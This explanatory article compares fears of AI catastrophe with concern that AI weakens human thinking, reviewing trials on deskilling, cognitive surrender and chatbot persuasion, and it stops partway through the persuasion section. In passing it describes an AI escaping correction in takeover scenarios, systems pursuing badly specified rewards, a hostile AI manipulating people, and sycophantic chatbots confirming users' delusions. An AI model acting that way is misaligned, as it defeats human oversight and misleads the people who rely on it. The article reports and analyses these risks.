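# AI as a Threat to Human Thinking and to Physical Safety: How the Two Concerns Compare

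## What the two concerns are and how they differ

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people associate with thought, such as writing, planning or recognising a face. Most of the current debate about its dangers concerns language models, which are programs that learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and produce new text in reply to a request. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude is a language model that people talk to. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, and take a series of steps toward a goal without a person approving each one.

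People who worry about AI disagree over which danger should come first. Some fear that weapons, cyberattacks or AI systems that act against human wishes will cause mass death or a loss of human control. Others fear that people will lose skills, judgement and a shared body of knowledge even if AI works as its makers intend.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). They gave no mechanism, probability or date for human extinction. The organisers explained in a preamble that people find it hard to voice concern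 about AI's most severe risks, and that they hoped a short text would open up discussion, as DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

Nir Eisikovits, of the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston, answered the statement that year in *AI Is an Existential Threat*, an essay that Scientific American reprinted. He called the fears of catastrophe "overblown and misdirected" and wrote that AI was existential only "in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense", because it can wear away abilities that people consider essential to being human. He argued that people stay good at making judgements, such as whom to hire or who should get a loan, through daily practice, and are likely to get worse as they hand more of these decisions to algorithms. He added that recommendation engines reduce the accidental discoveries people value, and that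 chatbots may end the writing assignments universities use to teach critical thinking.

Eisikovits's reason for dismissing catastrophe has held up poorly. He wrote in 2023 that AI applications execute specific tasks, cannot make broad judgements or plan toward goals, and lack independent access to critical infrastructure. In *To Work for Us, AI Must Not Think for Us* (2026), the Harvard economist Dani Rodrik described using AI to find datasets online, run statistical tests and produce tables with sensible commentary in under half an hour, work that would take a research assistant several days. This is far from being able to cause a pandemic, but the description of AI as confined to narrow tasks no longer fits. The argument about practice and judgement does not depend on that description.

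*AI's Catastrophic Risk Isn't Rogue Machines, It's Cognitive Surrender* (Evan Liu, 2026) is the newest version of Eisikovits's worry. Liu, a recent Harvard graduate, writes mainly about the motive to learn. He describes learning as a wager in which a student spends three years on tax law or organic chemistry, believing that the future will reward the effort. When a free tool produces competent analysis in seconds, the wager looks like a loss. Liu reports that classmates finish projects with a few prompts and that group work has shrunk to asking ChatGPT. He concedes that AI did not start this mood, since his generation already doubted that patience would be rewarded, for reasons such as debt and house prices. Despite the title, he argues only that this danger is serious, and does not compare it with rogue machines or argue that they are unlikely.

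The term in his title comes from Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, who define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberation. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, which means handing a discrete task to a tool such as a calculator. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the difference is whether the AI's answer supports the user's judgement or replaces it. In three experiments with 1,372 participants, Shaw and Nave set reasoning puzzles, offered an optional chatbot, and secretly varied whether the chatbot was right. In the first study, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people working alone when the chatbot was correct, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also raised people's confidence, even after errors.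 These results concern answers given during an experiment. Liu goes further, writing that the capacity for sustained thought weakens through disuse. That is a claim about cognitive harm, meaning lasting damage to a person's ability to learn, reason, remember or judge, and it needs separate evidence.

### Two claims about priority

The extinction statement belongs to the catastrophe framing, the view that AI policy should prioritize events that could kill very many people or end human control. Eisikovits and Liu represent the cognitive-harm framing, the view that AI's effects on thinking and knowledge deserve at least as much attention as physical catastrophe. Both are claims about priority, so someone who believes that an engineered pandemic is possible and that students are forgetting how to write must still decide which matters more.

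The strongest short argument for the catastrophe framing is that some mistakes allow no second attempt. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) follows the ordinary risk-management practice of asking what could go wrong before it does. It points out that when many people can get hold of a dangerous technology, a single malicious or reckless person is enough to cause a disaster, and that nobody can call back a pathogen after its release. The argument doesn't require a high probability of catastrophe. *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, an older page by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, makes a comparison with home insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire. But this comparison justifies only what the institute itself calls a modest investment in safety research. Putting catastrophe first requires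 some idea of how likely it is, and *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports critics' complaint that advocates of the framing assign probabilities without evidence.

The cognitive-harm concern has a different strength, which is that the harm could happen without malicious use, an accident or a further breakthrough. Rodrik makes this case most concisely. Each person who lets AI do the thinking may get a better result today, but people who work out problems themselves also add to the general knowledge that others draw on. Sensible private choices can therefore add up to a public loss. Rodrik draws on an economic model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, in whose extreme case general knowledge disappears completely. He says this is "only a theoretical possibility for now" and that other assumptions give better outcomes. He calls the displacement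 of human thought a greater risk than the loss of jobs, but he does not compare it with extinction. His column therefore supports the claim that the harm is large but leaves open whether it is as large as the physical threat.

The disagreement is partly over the word "existential". For Hendrycks and colleagues, an existential risk is a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, either extinction or something like a permanent dystopia. Eisikovits says the species "will survive such losses", so the harm he describes is not existential by that definition. Bristow and colleagues note in their glossary that others use the word more loosely, for threats to the existence of a particular person or community. Accumulative risk is existential risk that builds through many smaller harms instead of one decisive event, and under this idea some slow damage would meet the strict definition.

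### What the harm damages, how it arrives, and how good the evidence is

A title like Liu's combines several questions. "Rogue machines" suggests a sudden, forecast event that kills people, while "cognitive surrender" suggests a slow weakening of minds that is already visible in classrooms. These differences don't always occur together, so it helps to ask separately whether a harm damages bodies, minds or institutions, whether it comes as one event or accumulates, and whether anyone has observed it or only projected it.

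| Example | What it damages | How it arrives | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineered pandemic | Bodies, then institutions under strain | One release, then rapid spread | Projection, from parts that exist |
| An AI takeover | Institutions, possibly bodies | One event in the best-known stories; gradual handover in others | Projection |
| A student who never learns to write | One mind | Accumulation over years | Observation of the habit; the lasting effect is harder to show |
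| A user confirmed in a delusion | One mind, sometimes a body | Accumulation over many conversations | Individual cases; cause and frequency uncertain |
| A fall in shared knowledge | Institutions and the public stock of knowledge | Accumulation across a society | Projection, from an economic model |

The projected harms have very different degrees of support. Hendrycks and colleagues begin their pandemic scenario with a real attack. In 1995, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released poison on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people. They aimed to bring about the end of the world. The intent to kill on a vast scale is therefore documented, and Hendrycks and colleagues project that AI will supply the skill that such groups have lacked. A takeover requires more steps, because a system must become capable, acquire goals that conflict with human ones, and escape correction. Researchers have seen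 parts of this happen, such as when systems pursued a badly specified reward during training, a kind of example that *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) cites, but the whole sequence remains a forecast.

A student who never learns to write has failed to acquire a skill, which differs from deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice. Deskilling shows up as a decline from an earlier level, but a student who never had the ability has no earlier level, so the harm becomes visible only in comparison with students who learned without AI. Teachers can see that a chatbot wrote a term paper well before anyone can show what the student is unable to do ten years later.

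When a chatbot confirms a user's delusion, the harm is related but distinct. The user may reason as well as ever, but from false premises that the chatbot keeps endorsing. Researchers call this sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The harm is epistemic, meaning that it damages how people or societies form true beliefs. One case is not enough to tell whether the chatbot created the delusion or reinforced an existing one.

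Cognitive harms are usually described as already happening and physical harms as predicted, and the fall in shared knowledge fits that division least well. It is a slow harm to thinking, so it belongs with the cognitive concerns, but the evidence for it is as much a projection as the evidence for an AI takeover. Advocates of the cognitive-harm framing often say they have the advantage of discussing things that have already happened. That is at least partly true of the student and the deluded user. But when they warn that knowledge will collapse across a whole society, they ask for the same kind of trust in a model of the future that they refuse to give their opponents.

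The categories that researchers use for catastrophic AI risks are fairly subjective, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). Takeover is especially hard to classify. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an AI slipping out of control, but also companies and armies ceding control step by step because their competitors are doing so. In the second case, the harm builds up gradually, as with the other cumulative harms.

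### Robots, and the rest of everyday harm

"Robot takeover" is a popular but misleading shorthand for the catastrophe framing. Hendrycks and colleagues sort the dangers into malicious use, competition between companies or states, accidents inside the organisations that build AI, and AI systems that escape control. Autonomous weapons, which they place under competition, may well be robots, but most of the other scenarios don't need a machine with a body, such as a terrorist using a chatbot's advice on pathogens, the theft of a powerful model, or a cyberattack that sets off a war. Even an AI with hostile aims would need "merely an internet connection", according to the Future of Life Institute, since it could pay or manipulate people to do the physical work. The institute adds that the AI need not be conscious or malevolent to be dangerous, only very good at pursuing a goal that conflicts with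 ours.

Cognitive harm is only one kind of everyday harm, the harm that AI already does in ordinary use. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite a classification with seven kinds: biased representation, toxic content, misinformation, loss of privacy, damage to users' autonomy through over-reliance, economic harm and environmental harm. Eisikovits also separates the loss of judgement from other everyday harms, and ranks it above them. He grants that voice-cloning fraud and biased loan decisions are big problems but calls them "hardly cataclysmic". A campaigner against biased hiring software could object to that ranking as strongly as someone who fears a pandemic. Because these harms are distinct, evidence that AI discriminates against job applicants doesn't show that it weakens anyone's reasoning.

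The advocates don't form two separate camps either. Hendrycks and colleagues include dependence on AI systems in their overview of catastrophic risks, along with propaganda that erodes "consensus reality", meaning people's agreement on basic facts. When the Center for AI Safety announced the extinction statement, it also said that addressing the harms people already feel is crucial. Eisikovits, on the other hand, argues that fear of an AI cataclysm obscures subtler harms. His argument is an early form of the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to AI catastrophe reduces attention to harms happening now.

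### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

Before anyone wrote about cognitive surrender, researchers often described disagreements of this kind as a split between "near-term" and "long-term" concerns. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, compared the definitions in use and found that the labels mixed at least four dimensions:

- capabilities, whether the concern is with today's AI or with much more advanced systems;
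- impacts, whether the effects fall now or far in the future;
- certainty, whether the problem is well understood or speculative;
- extremity, whether to look at effects of every size or mainly at the very large.

If a student relies on today's AI and never learns to write, the effects may last a working lifetime, so the problem is both near-term and long-term, and neither label is informative. An engineered pandemic would be extreme in scale and immediate in its effects, and the AI that contributed to it might be only somewhat better than today's.

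The confusion has misdirected some arguments. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it would come soon. Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed about whether work on the problem was already important and feasible, which a survey of arrival dates could not settle.

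The labels "near-term" and "long-term" have also dated. The Future of Life Institute once wrote that most people who worried about superhuman AI expected it to be at least decades away. It cites a 2015 poll in which AI researchers' median estimate was that human-level AI, a lower bar than superhuman AI, would be at least 50% likely by 2045. By 2023 Hendrycks and colleagues were writing about present-day systems and those likely to exist in the near future. Bristow and colleagues argue that "near-term" is inaccurate because bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, and that it can make people who work on these problems sound short-sighted. They also object that "long-term" makes the people who use it sound far-sighted, although failures to control AI may do significant harm within a decade.

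Dividing AI concerns into near-term and long-term also hides how the two sets of problems affect each other. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, call it a mistake to see them as disconnected. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) argues that how a society handles its current AI problems will considerably affect how vulnerable it is to the dangers of more advanced systems.

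## How reliance on AI can weaken skill and judgement

The argument that AI weakens thinking depends on several steps, and evidence for one step doesn't establish the next. The first is cognitive offloading, which means using a tool to reduce mental effort. People do this whenever they write a shopping list, usually without harm. But if a tool does work that would otherwise have given them practice, they practise less. They may then lose the skill (deskilling) or, if they are beginners, never acquire it. In the last step, they can no longer tell when the tool is wrong.

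A junior programmer who needs an unfamiliar library, a package of ready-made code with its own rules, could read the documentation and try things until they work. If she instead asks a chatbot for the finished program and it runs the first time, she never meets the errors that would have taught her how the library behaves. After a year of this, she produces plenty of code that she can't explain, and she can't notice when the chatbot makes a subtle mistake. Cognitive surrender is then no longer a choice, because she would have to learn the library before she could check the chatbot's work.

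In the Nautilus article *AI Might Not Harm Us in the Way You Think* (2025), Iris van Rooij, a computational cognitive scientist at Radboud University, describes a "downward spiral" in which people lose expertise by not practising and then miss errors that only an expert would see. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, distinguish excessive dependence on AI from excessive trust in it. One can occur without the other. For example, a lawyer may distrust every citation a chatbot gives her and still be unable to draft a brief without it.

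Reliance on AI may not always weaken skill. A worker who offloads routine tasks could spend the time on harder ones and gain skill there, as Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) accept in principle in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. Researchers have to measure whether this happens, and the answer depends heavily on when they measure it.

### Mistakes made with the chatbot open

Some researchers compare people's work while a chatbot is available. Others take it away and test people alone a few minutes later, and a very few test them again after weeks or months. News reports tend not to distinguish between these tests, but only the ones without the chatbot bear directly on the claim that AI weakens people's abilities. Poor work done with a chatbot may show only that people trusted it when they shouldn't have.

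Shaw and Nave's experiments tested people while they had access to a secretly faulty chatbot. *A Narrow Review of the Research on AI’s Negative Impacts*, a forum post summarising the literature, adds that participants often adopted faulty recommendations even after errors. This is good evidence that an AI's mistakes pass into people's decisions, but it is not evidence that the participants reasoned any worse on their own afterwards.

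Two much-quoted surveys are even weaker evidence of harm. Lee and colleagues (2025), of Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who reported less mental effort when they used generative AI. Gerlich (2025) found that frequent users of AI tools showed weaker critical thinking, especially those aged 17 to 25, and that cognitive offloading statistically accounted for part of the link. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither can show whether AI use weakens thinking or people who dislike hard thinking use AI more. People use AI to save effort, so reporting less effort doesn't mean they have less ability.

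Nataliya Kosmyna of MIT and her colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to write short essays with ChatGPT, with Google search, or with neither, and recorded their brains' electrical signals through the scalp using electroencephalography (EEG). The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, as Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* recounts, and most people who wrote with the chatbot could not accurately quote their own essays. When the researchers later swapped the conditions, people who had begun with ChatGPT and now wrote alone showed weaker memory-related signals than people who had begun alone and now had ChatGPT. This comparison is hard to interpret because the groups differed both in how they had begun and in whether they had ChatGPT during the recording.

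Kosmyna said that the study did not find that AI made anyone "stupid", and that it recorded brain activity during one task, not permanent damage. The paper had not been peer reviewed when it drew wide attention. Sam Gilbert, a cognitive neuroscientist at University College London, says in Nautilus that scans of people using AI show how they approach one challenge. Lower brain activity is to be expected when a machine writes the essay. The writers' failure to remember their essays is more informative, because it suggests that they learned little from producing them.

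### Worse results once the chatbot is gone

The best evidence comes from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets AI, so the groups should otherwise be alike. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports the largest such trial in a school, held at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat a closed-book exam with problems closely matching the practice ones. The school had already placed pupils in classes at random, and the researchers gave each class one of three arrangements for the practice period. Some classes had only books and notes. Others had "GPT Base", a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4 much as ChatGPT would. The rest had "GPT Tutor", the same model with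 the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints without giving away the answer.

During practice, the classes with books averaged 0.28 out of 1. GPT Base raised that by 0.137, or 48%, and GPT Tutor by 0.361, or 127%. On the exam, which pupils took without any help, the classes with books averaged 0.321 and the GPT Base classes scored 0.054 lower. This is the 17% drop that most summaries quote, and it equals about a fifth of the spread of scores among pupils. The true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.10. The GPT Tutor classes scored 0.004 lower, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The words "Without Guardrails" were added to the title, and they matter because the harm showed up only with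 GPT Base.

Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had mainly used the chatbot as a "crutch". The most common message from the GPT Base pupils was "What is the answer?" The chatbot could also have harmed their exam results by teaching them wrong methods, since GPT-4 was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it each of the 57 practice problems ten times. They therefore checked whether the exam loss was larger on problems whose practice version GPT-4 tended to get wrong. They found no clear sign of this for errors of logic, which were by far the most common, and only weak signs for slips of arithmetic.

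In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) test the crutch explanation more cleanly, because their assistant always had the right answer. (The lead author is Grace Liu, not the essayist Evan Liu.) They ran three randomised trials with a total of 1,222 adults recruited online. In the first two, participants worked through a series of fraction problems, and half of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. The third trial followed the same design with reading-comprehension questions.

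The researchers report the gaps as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In the first trial, people who had lost their assistant solved 57% of the final problems, against 74% for those who had worked alone throughout (*d* = −0.45). But the researchers had dropped anyone who failed the practice problems, and the assistant had helped some weak participants pass, so the comparison was unfair to the AI group. For the second trial, they screened people with an unaided pretest instead, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77% (*d* = −0.20). This trial is the largest and best controlled, and its figure is close to the one from the Turkish school. In reading comprehension, the gap was 76% against 89% (*d* = −0.42).

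People don't lose the ability to add fractions in fifteen minutes, so something else must explain the drop. Part of it is reduced effort. Participants could skip a problem without penalty, and those who had lost their assistant skipped more often than the control group, at 20% against 11% in the first trial and 8% against 1% in the reading trial. In the second trial the difference was 10% against 7%, which could be chance. Even if the AI group would have answered every extra skipped problem correctly, skipping would explain only about half of the shortfall in each trial. The rest may be because the control group got practice that the AI group didn't.

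Liu and colleagues suggest that when AI finishes tasks in seconds, people come to expect tasks to take less time, which makes working alone feel harder and offloading more attractive the next time. They offer this as an explanation for the skipping but did not test it. The participants also had little reason to persist, since their pay did not depend on correct answers.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested something close to the case of the junior programmer. They gave 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Everyone could search the web, and half could also use a GPT-4o assistant that was able to write the complete solution. All of them then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The paper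 gives the difference as 17%, but its reported gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz is closer to 15%. The effect is large for an experiment of this kind (*d* = 0.74), but with 26 people in each group its exact size is uncertain. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The widest gap was in debugging, the skill of finding out why code fails. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the number of errors programmers met during the tasks. The typical programmer without AI had to resolve three, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one. People also need debugging skill to catch an AI's faulty code, so this result comes closest to the last step of the mechanism, but the quiz did not test whether these programmers went on to approve bad code at work. Shen and Tamkin did the research through Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, so a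 commercial motive would have favored the opposite finding.

In their pilot studies on the first recruitment platform, 35% of participants in the group without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after explicit warnings. The researchers moved to another platform and verified compliance from screen recordings. In any online trial without such checks, some participants assigned to work without AI may be using it.

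Other trials found that people did not keep the gains they made with AI, which is a milder result than a loss of skill. Wiles and colleagues studied non-technical consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used AI for data-science tasks. The consultants' new technical abilities did not persist once they lost access to the tool, which the study compared to an "exoskeleton". Wu and colleagues found that AI improved everyday writing, such as performance reviews and welcome emails, but the improvement did not carry over to the next task that people did alone. These findings show that AI-assisted work is a poor way to learn, which is a problem for firms that hope to train staff by giving them chatbots, but they don't show that anyone lost skills they already had.

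### Whether the loss lasts

All these trials tested people within about an hour. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, and Shen and Tamkin note that real skills form over months or years. The closest test of whether such effects last is a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025), described in *A Narrow Review of the Research on AI’s Negative Impacts*. Students who had studied with ChatGPT scored significantly lower on a surprise test 45 days later than students who had studied in the traditional way. A gap in learning can therefore last six weeks, but it reflects knowledge the students didn't acquire, and could still gain by studying the material again, rather than an ability they lost.

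To study deskilling in the strict sense, researchers need people who were already good at something. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who perform colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel by camera during which software can point out suspicious growths. They reported a risk of deskilling among doctors who had been exposed to AI. The study is described in its title as a "multicentre, observational study", though its finding is often quoted as though it came from an experiment. The doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so other changes over the same period, such as in the mix of patients or the doctors' workload, could have caused some of any decline in their unaided work. Liu and colleagues class the study with the correlational evidence.

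Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose productivity rose early on but whose expertise gradually eroded. Together with the colonoscopy work, the study makes it reasonable to suspect deskilling among experienced doctors. Medicine is a good place to look for deskilling because doctors see many similar cases and their accuracy can be scored. But the study had no randomised comparison group, so it can't show how much of the erosion AI caused.

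Gilbert doubts that a decisive experiment is possible. To show lasting harm, he tells Nautilus, researchers would have to compare people with sustained exposure to chatbots against people who had never used them. Few such people remain, and keeping a group away from the technology for years would be unethical. He calls the evidence for "digital dementia", a 2012 term for mental decline caused by technology, "extremely weak". Some studies that followed older adults for up to two decades found a lower risk of cognitive impairment among those who used digital technology. But this evidence of Gilbert's is observational, like the evidence of harm, and healthier people may be more likely to take up computers. The studies also concern technology from before chatbots.

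However, he is too pessimistic about what researchers can do. They could randomise whether trainees in one trade use AI for one skill, then test them all unaided at the end of the year. Nobody would have to avoid AI altogether. The Turkish school trial was an early, short version of this, covering about 15% of a semester's mathematics.

*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis published in May 2026 that combines the results of many studies, found no significant difference in effects between short and long interventions, or between versions of ChatGPT. If AI did steadily increasing damage to university students, longer interventions should show worse results, and the analysis shows no sign of that. But failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that there isn't one, and even a whole course is short compared with a career.

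### How the manner of use changes the result

The trials also contain evidence that some people use AI without learning less. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of their AI group and sorted the participants by how they worked.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked it to write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
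| Asked it repeatedly to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

People who asked the AI questions to improve their understanding did about as well as the group without AI. People who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes compared with 23 for the group without AI, but learned little. Repeatedly using the AI to debug was the worst approach because it was slow and taught people little. Retyping the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores.

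The trial can't establish that how people used AI "influenced how much information they retained", though Anthropic writes this in its own summary. Participants were randomly assigned to have the assistant or not, but they chose how to use it, and curious or able people may ask better questions and also score better on quizzes. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% is based on two people.

The same problem affects the usage data from Liu and colleagues. In their second trial, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, very close to the 77% solved by the control group, which had no assistant. Those who had the assistant but ignored it solved 89%. Ignoring the assistant can't have taught them more than not having one, so they were probably more capable or more motivated from the start, in ways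 that a short pretest of easy problems missed. The same could be partly true of those who asked for hints.

The trial by Bastani and colleagues avoids this difficulty because classes did not choose their chatbot, and the hint-giving version removed the harm. That version also had the correct solutions, which the ordinary one lacked, so the trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from withholding answers. Pupils who used it more than doubled their practice scores but did no better on the exam than classes with books. In an earlier experiment with 274 people, however, reported in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, hints written by ChatGPT produced learning gains of 17% in mathematics, against 1.85% without help. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, published in March 2026, found that an AI mentor which refused to supply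 answers could help disadvantaged students manage their own learning.

When people turn to AI also seems to matter. *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?* (Pillay, 2026) describes research from the universities of Chicago and Toronto in which people had to analyse documents and argue critically. When they had too little time, having AI from the start improved their work. When they had enough time, early use made their work worse, because they remembered less, narrowed their thinking too soon and stuck to the model's first framing. Those who thought the problem through before turning to AI engaged more with opposing views. Steven Shaw, co-author of the cognitive surrender paper, says that he always tries "to think first and then prompt" in his own work.

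People often do the opposite when nobody is guiding them. Most participants in the fractions trial went straight for the answers. Transformer reports that in Anthropic's analysis of about a million conversations from August 2025, users asked Claude to produce something with minimal input in 49.1% of cases and did a substantial share of the work themselves in 47%. Many of those who gave minimal input probably had no wish to learn, and someone who needs a spreadsheet formatted loses nothing by delegating it. Agents need even less human participation than a chat window, and Shen and Tamkin expect people who use them to learn less than the participants in their own study did.

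People also can't be relied on to notice the problem. Pupils who used GPT Base did worse on the exam but didn't believe they had learned less, and pupils who used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better when they hadn't. Students who feel they are learning have no reason to change how they work. The harm may also be greater for less educated people, who were more likely to trust AI blindly in a qualitative study cited by Transformer.

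### Whether AI is just another tool for the mind

The philosopher Andy Clark would say that much of this alarm comes from misunderstanding what a mind is. In 1998 he and David Chalmers proposed that the mind is a hybrid system that includes the notebooks and other tools people use to think. On this view of the "extended mind", someone who stores phone numbers in her phone has lost nothing, because she and the phone together still know them. In a passage that Transformer quotes, Clark writes that the brain is "unconcerned about where and how things get done".

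Gilbert objects that people once feared Google would make us stupid and television would shorten attention spans, and he tells Pillay that anyone repeating the claim needs "a really good argument" for why this time is different. Such fears go back much further. Nautilus cites Socrates' warning, which survives only because Plato wrote it down, that writing would make learners forgetful.

Earlier warnings that new technology would weaken human abilities were often right about the facts. Researchers reported in 2011, for example, that people who expect to have the internet remember how to find information better than the information itself. But the critics overestimated how much such changes mattered. Few people miss the ability to recite long poems or to find their way across a city by memory. The useful question is therefore which abilities people can do without.

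Relying on a phone for directions is fairly safe, because directions are nearly always available and rarely wrong, and a driver who is misdirected finds out by arriving at the wrong place. Arithmetic is a harder case. A calculator is more reliable than any person, but children may still need the skill to learn something else. Liu and colleagues point out that any calculator can solve the fraction problems in their study, but a child who never grasps fractions can't go on to algebra. An adult who has learned algebra can safely let long division go. The US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to minimise their use of autopilot, as Bastani and colleagues note, because a pilot has to take over when the autopilot fails. A reliable tool can make a backup skill harder to keep even though people still need it.

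Reasoning is harder to hand over safely than memory or calculation. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, accept that people have always thought with tools, which have usually reorganised their thinking rather than weakened it. They argue that earlier tools supported separate functions such as memory and calculation, whereas AI generates explanations, weighs evidence and recommends what to do. A person using a calculator still decides which sum to do and whether the result makes sense, but a person using a chatbot can hand over both decisions. Errors in reasoning can also be harder to notice. A faulty legal argument is less obvious than a wrong address, and someone who can't reason about the case can't tell a sound argument from one that is only fluent.

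Zana Buçinca, who studies how people work with AI, told Pillay that as a result "we're killing the path to become an expert", while assuming that experts will be there to supervise the machines. This is a problem only if AI is wrong often enough to need supervision. If AI becomes as dependable as a calculator at some kind of reasoning, the case for keeping people able to check that reasoning gets much weaker, and the problem no longer applies there. It is worst in the stage before that, when a system is right so often that people rarely practise checking it but still wrong often enough to hurt them. Some questions, though, have no right answer for a better model to find. Shaw's example is the choices that people can only make for themselves, where a person who takes the chatbot's answer has given up the decision, however sensible the answer is.

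Clark does not defend every use of AI either. He distinguishes delegating to it from cooperating with it. In cooperation, better prompts bring better output, which leads to better prompts. He says that people will have to hone their judgement about when to rely on AI. In the trials, the programmers who asked questions were cooperating, and those who pasted in finished code were delegating. Beginners have the most to gain from cooperating, but they also have the least basis for judging when to delegate.

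Gilbert's best argument is that losing the incentive to use an ability is different from losing the capacity to use it. Maps took away the reason to memorise routes, he says, but people could still do it if they had to. This fits the skipped fraction problems, where some people seem to have stopped trying rather than lost the ability. It also fits the lack of evidence that chatbots damage memory or reasoning in general, and he is probably right about that for now. But he is talking about basic human abilities, and the strongest trials are about learned ones. People have to learn to debug Trio programs, read a scan or draft a contract. Someone who already has such a skill may keep much of it through years of light use, but a student who loses the incentive before learning it has no capacity to fall back on.

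## How AI can change what people believe

A person can come to believe something false without losing any of her skills, if most of the facts she sees are wrong or if someone has selected them to favour one conclusion. AI can have this effect when someone uses it to persuade people, when it agrees with its users too readily, and when a user relies on it so heavily that few other people are left to contradict it. The evidence on persuasion is much stronger than the evidence on chatbots and delusion. Tens of thousands of people have taken part in randomised experiments on persuasion, while most of what is known about delusion comes from individual cases and from companies' counts of their own users.

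### How researchers measure persuasion

Researchers ask people how strongly they agree with a statement, let them talk to a chatbot, and then ask again. Answers can also change because opinions drift or because some people say what they think the researchers want to hear. To account for this, researchers randomly assign other people to a control group, which has no persuasive conversation, and compare the two groups' final answers. If the persuasion group averages 60 on a 100-point scale and the control group averages 50, the effect is 10 points. That could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people changed their minds completely. To find out whether the change lasts, researchers ask again weeks or months later.

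In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much talking to a chatbot changed people's opinions, using 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The average conversation took nine minutes, and the average version of the chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

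In these experiments, giving the models personal information about the participants added less than half a point to their persuasive effect, although many people fear that AI will tailor its arguments to each person's weak spots. Other researchers have found larger effects. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a 2026 paper, cites work by Matz and colleagues in which messages matched to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. The number of facts mattered most in the experiments by Hackenburg's team. Models told to fill the conversation with evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible, and each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

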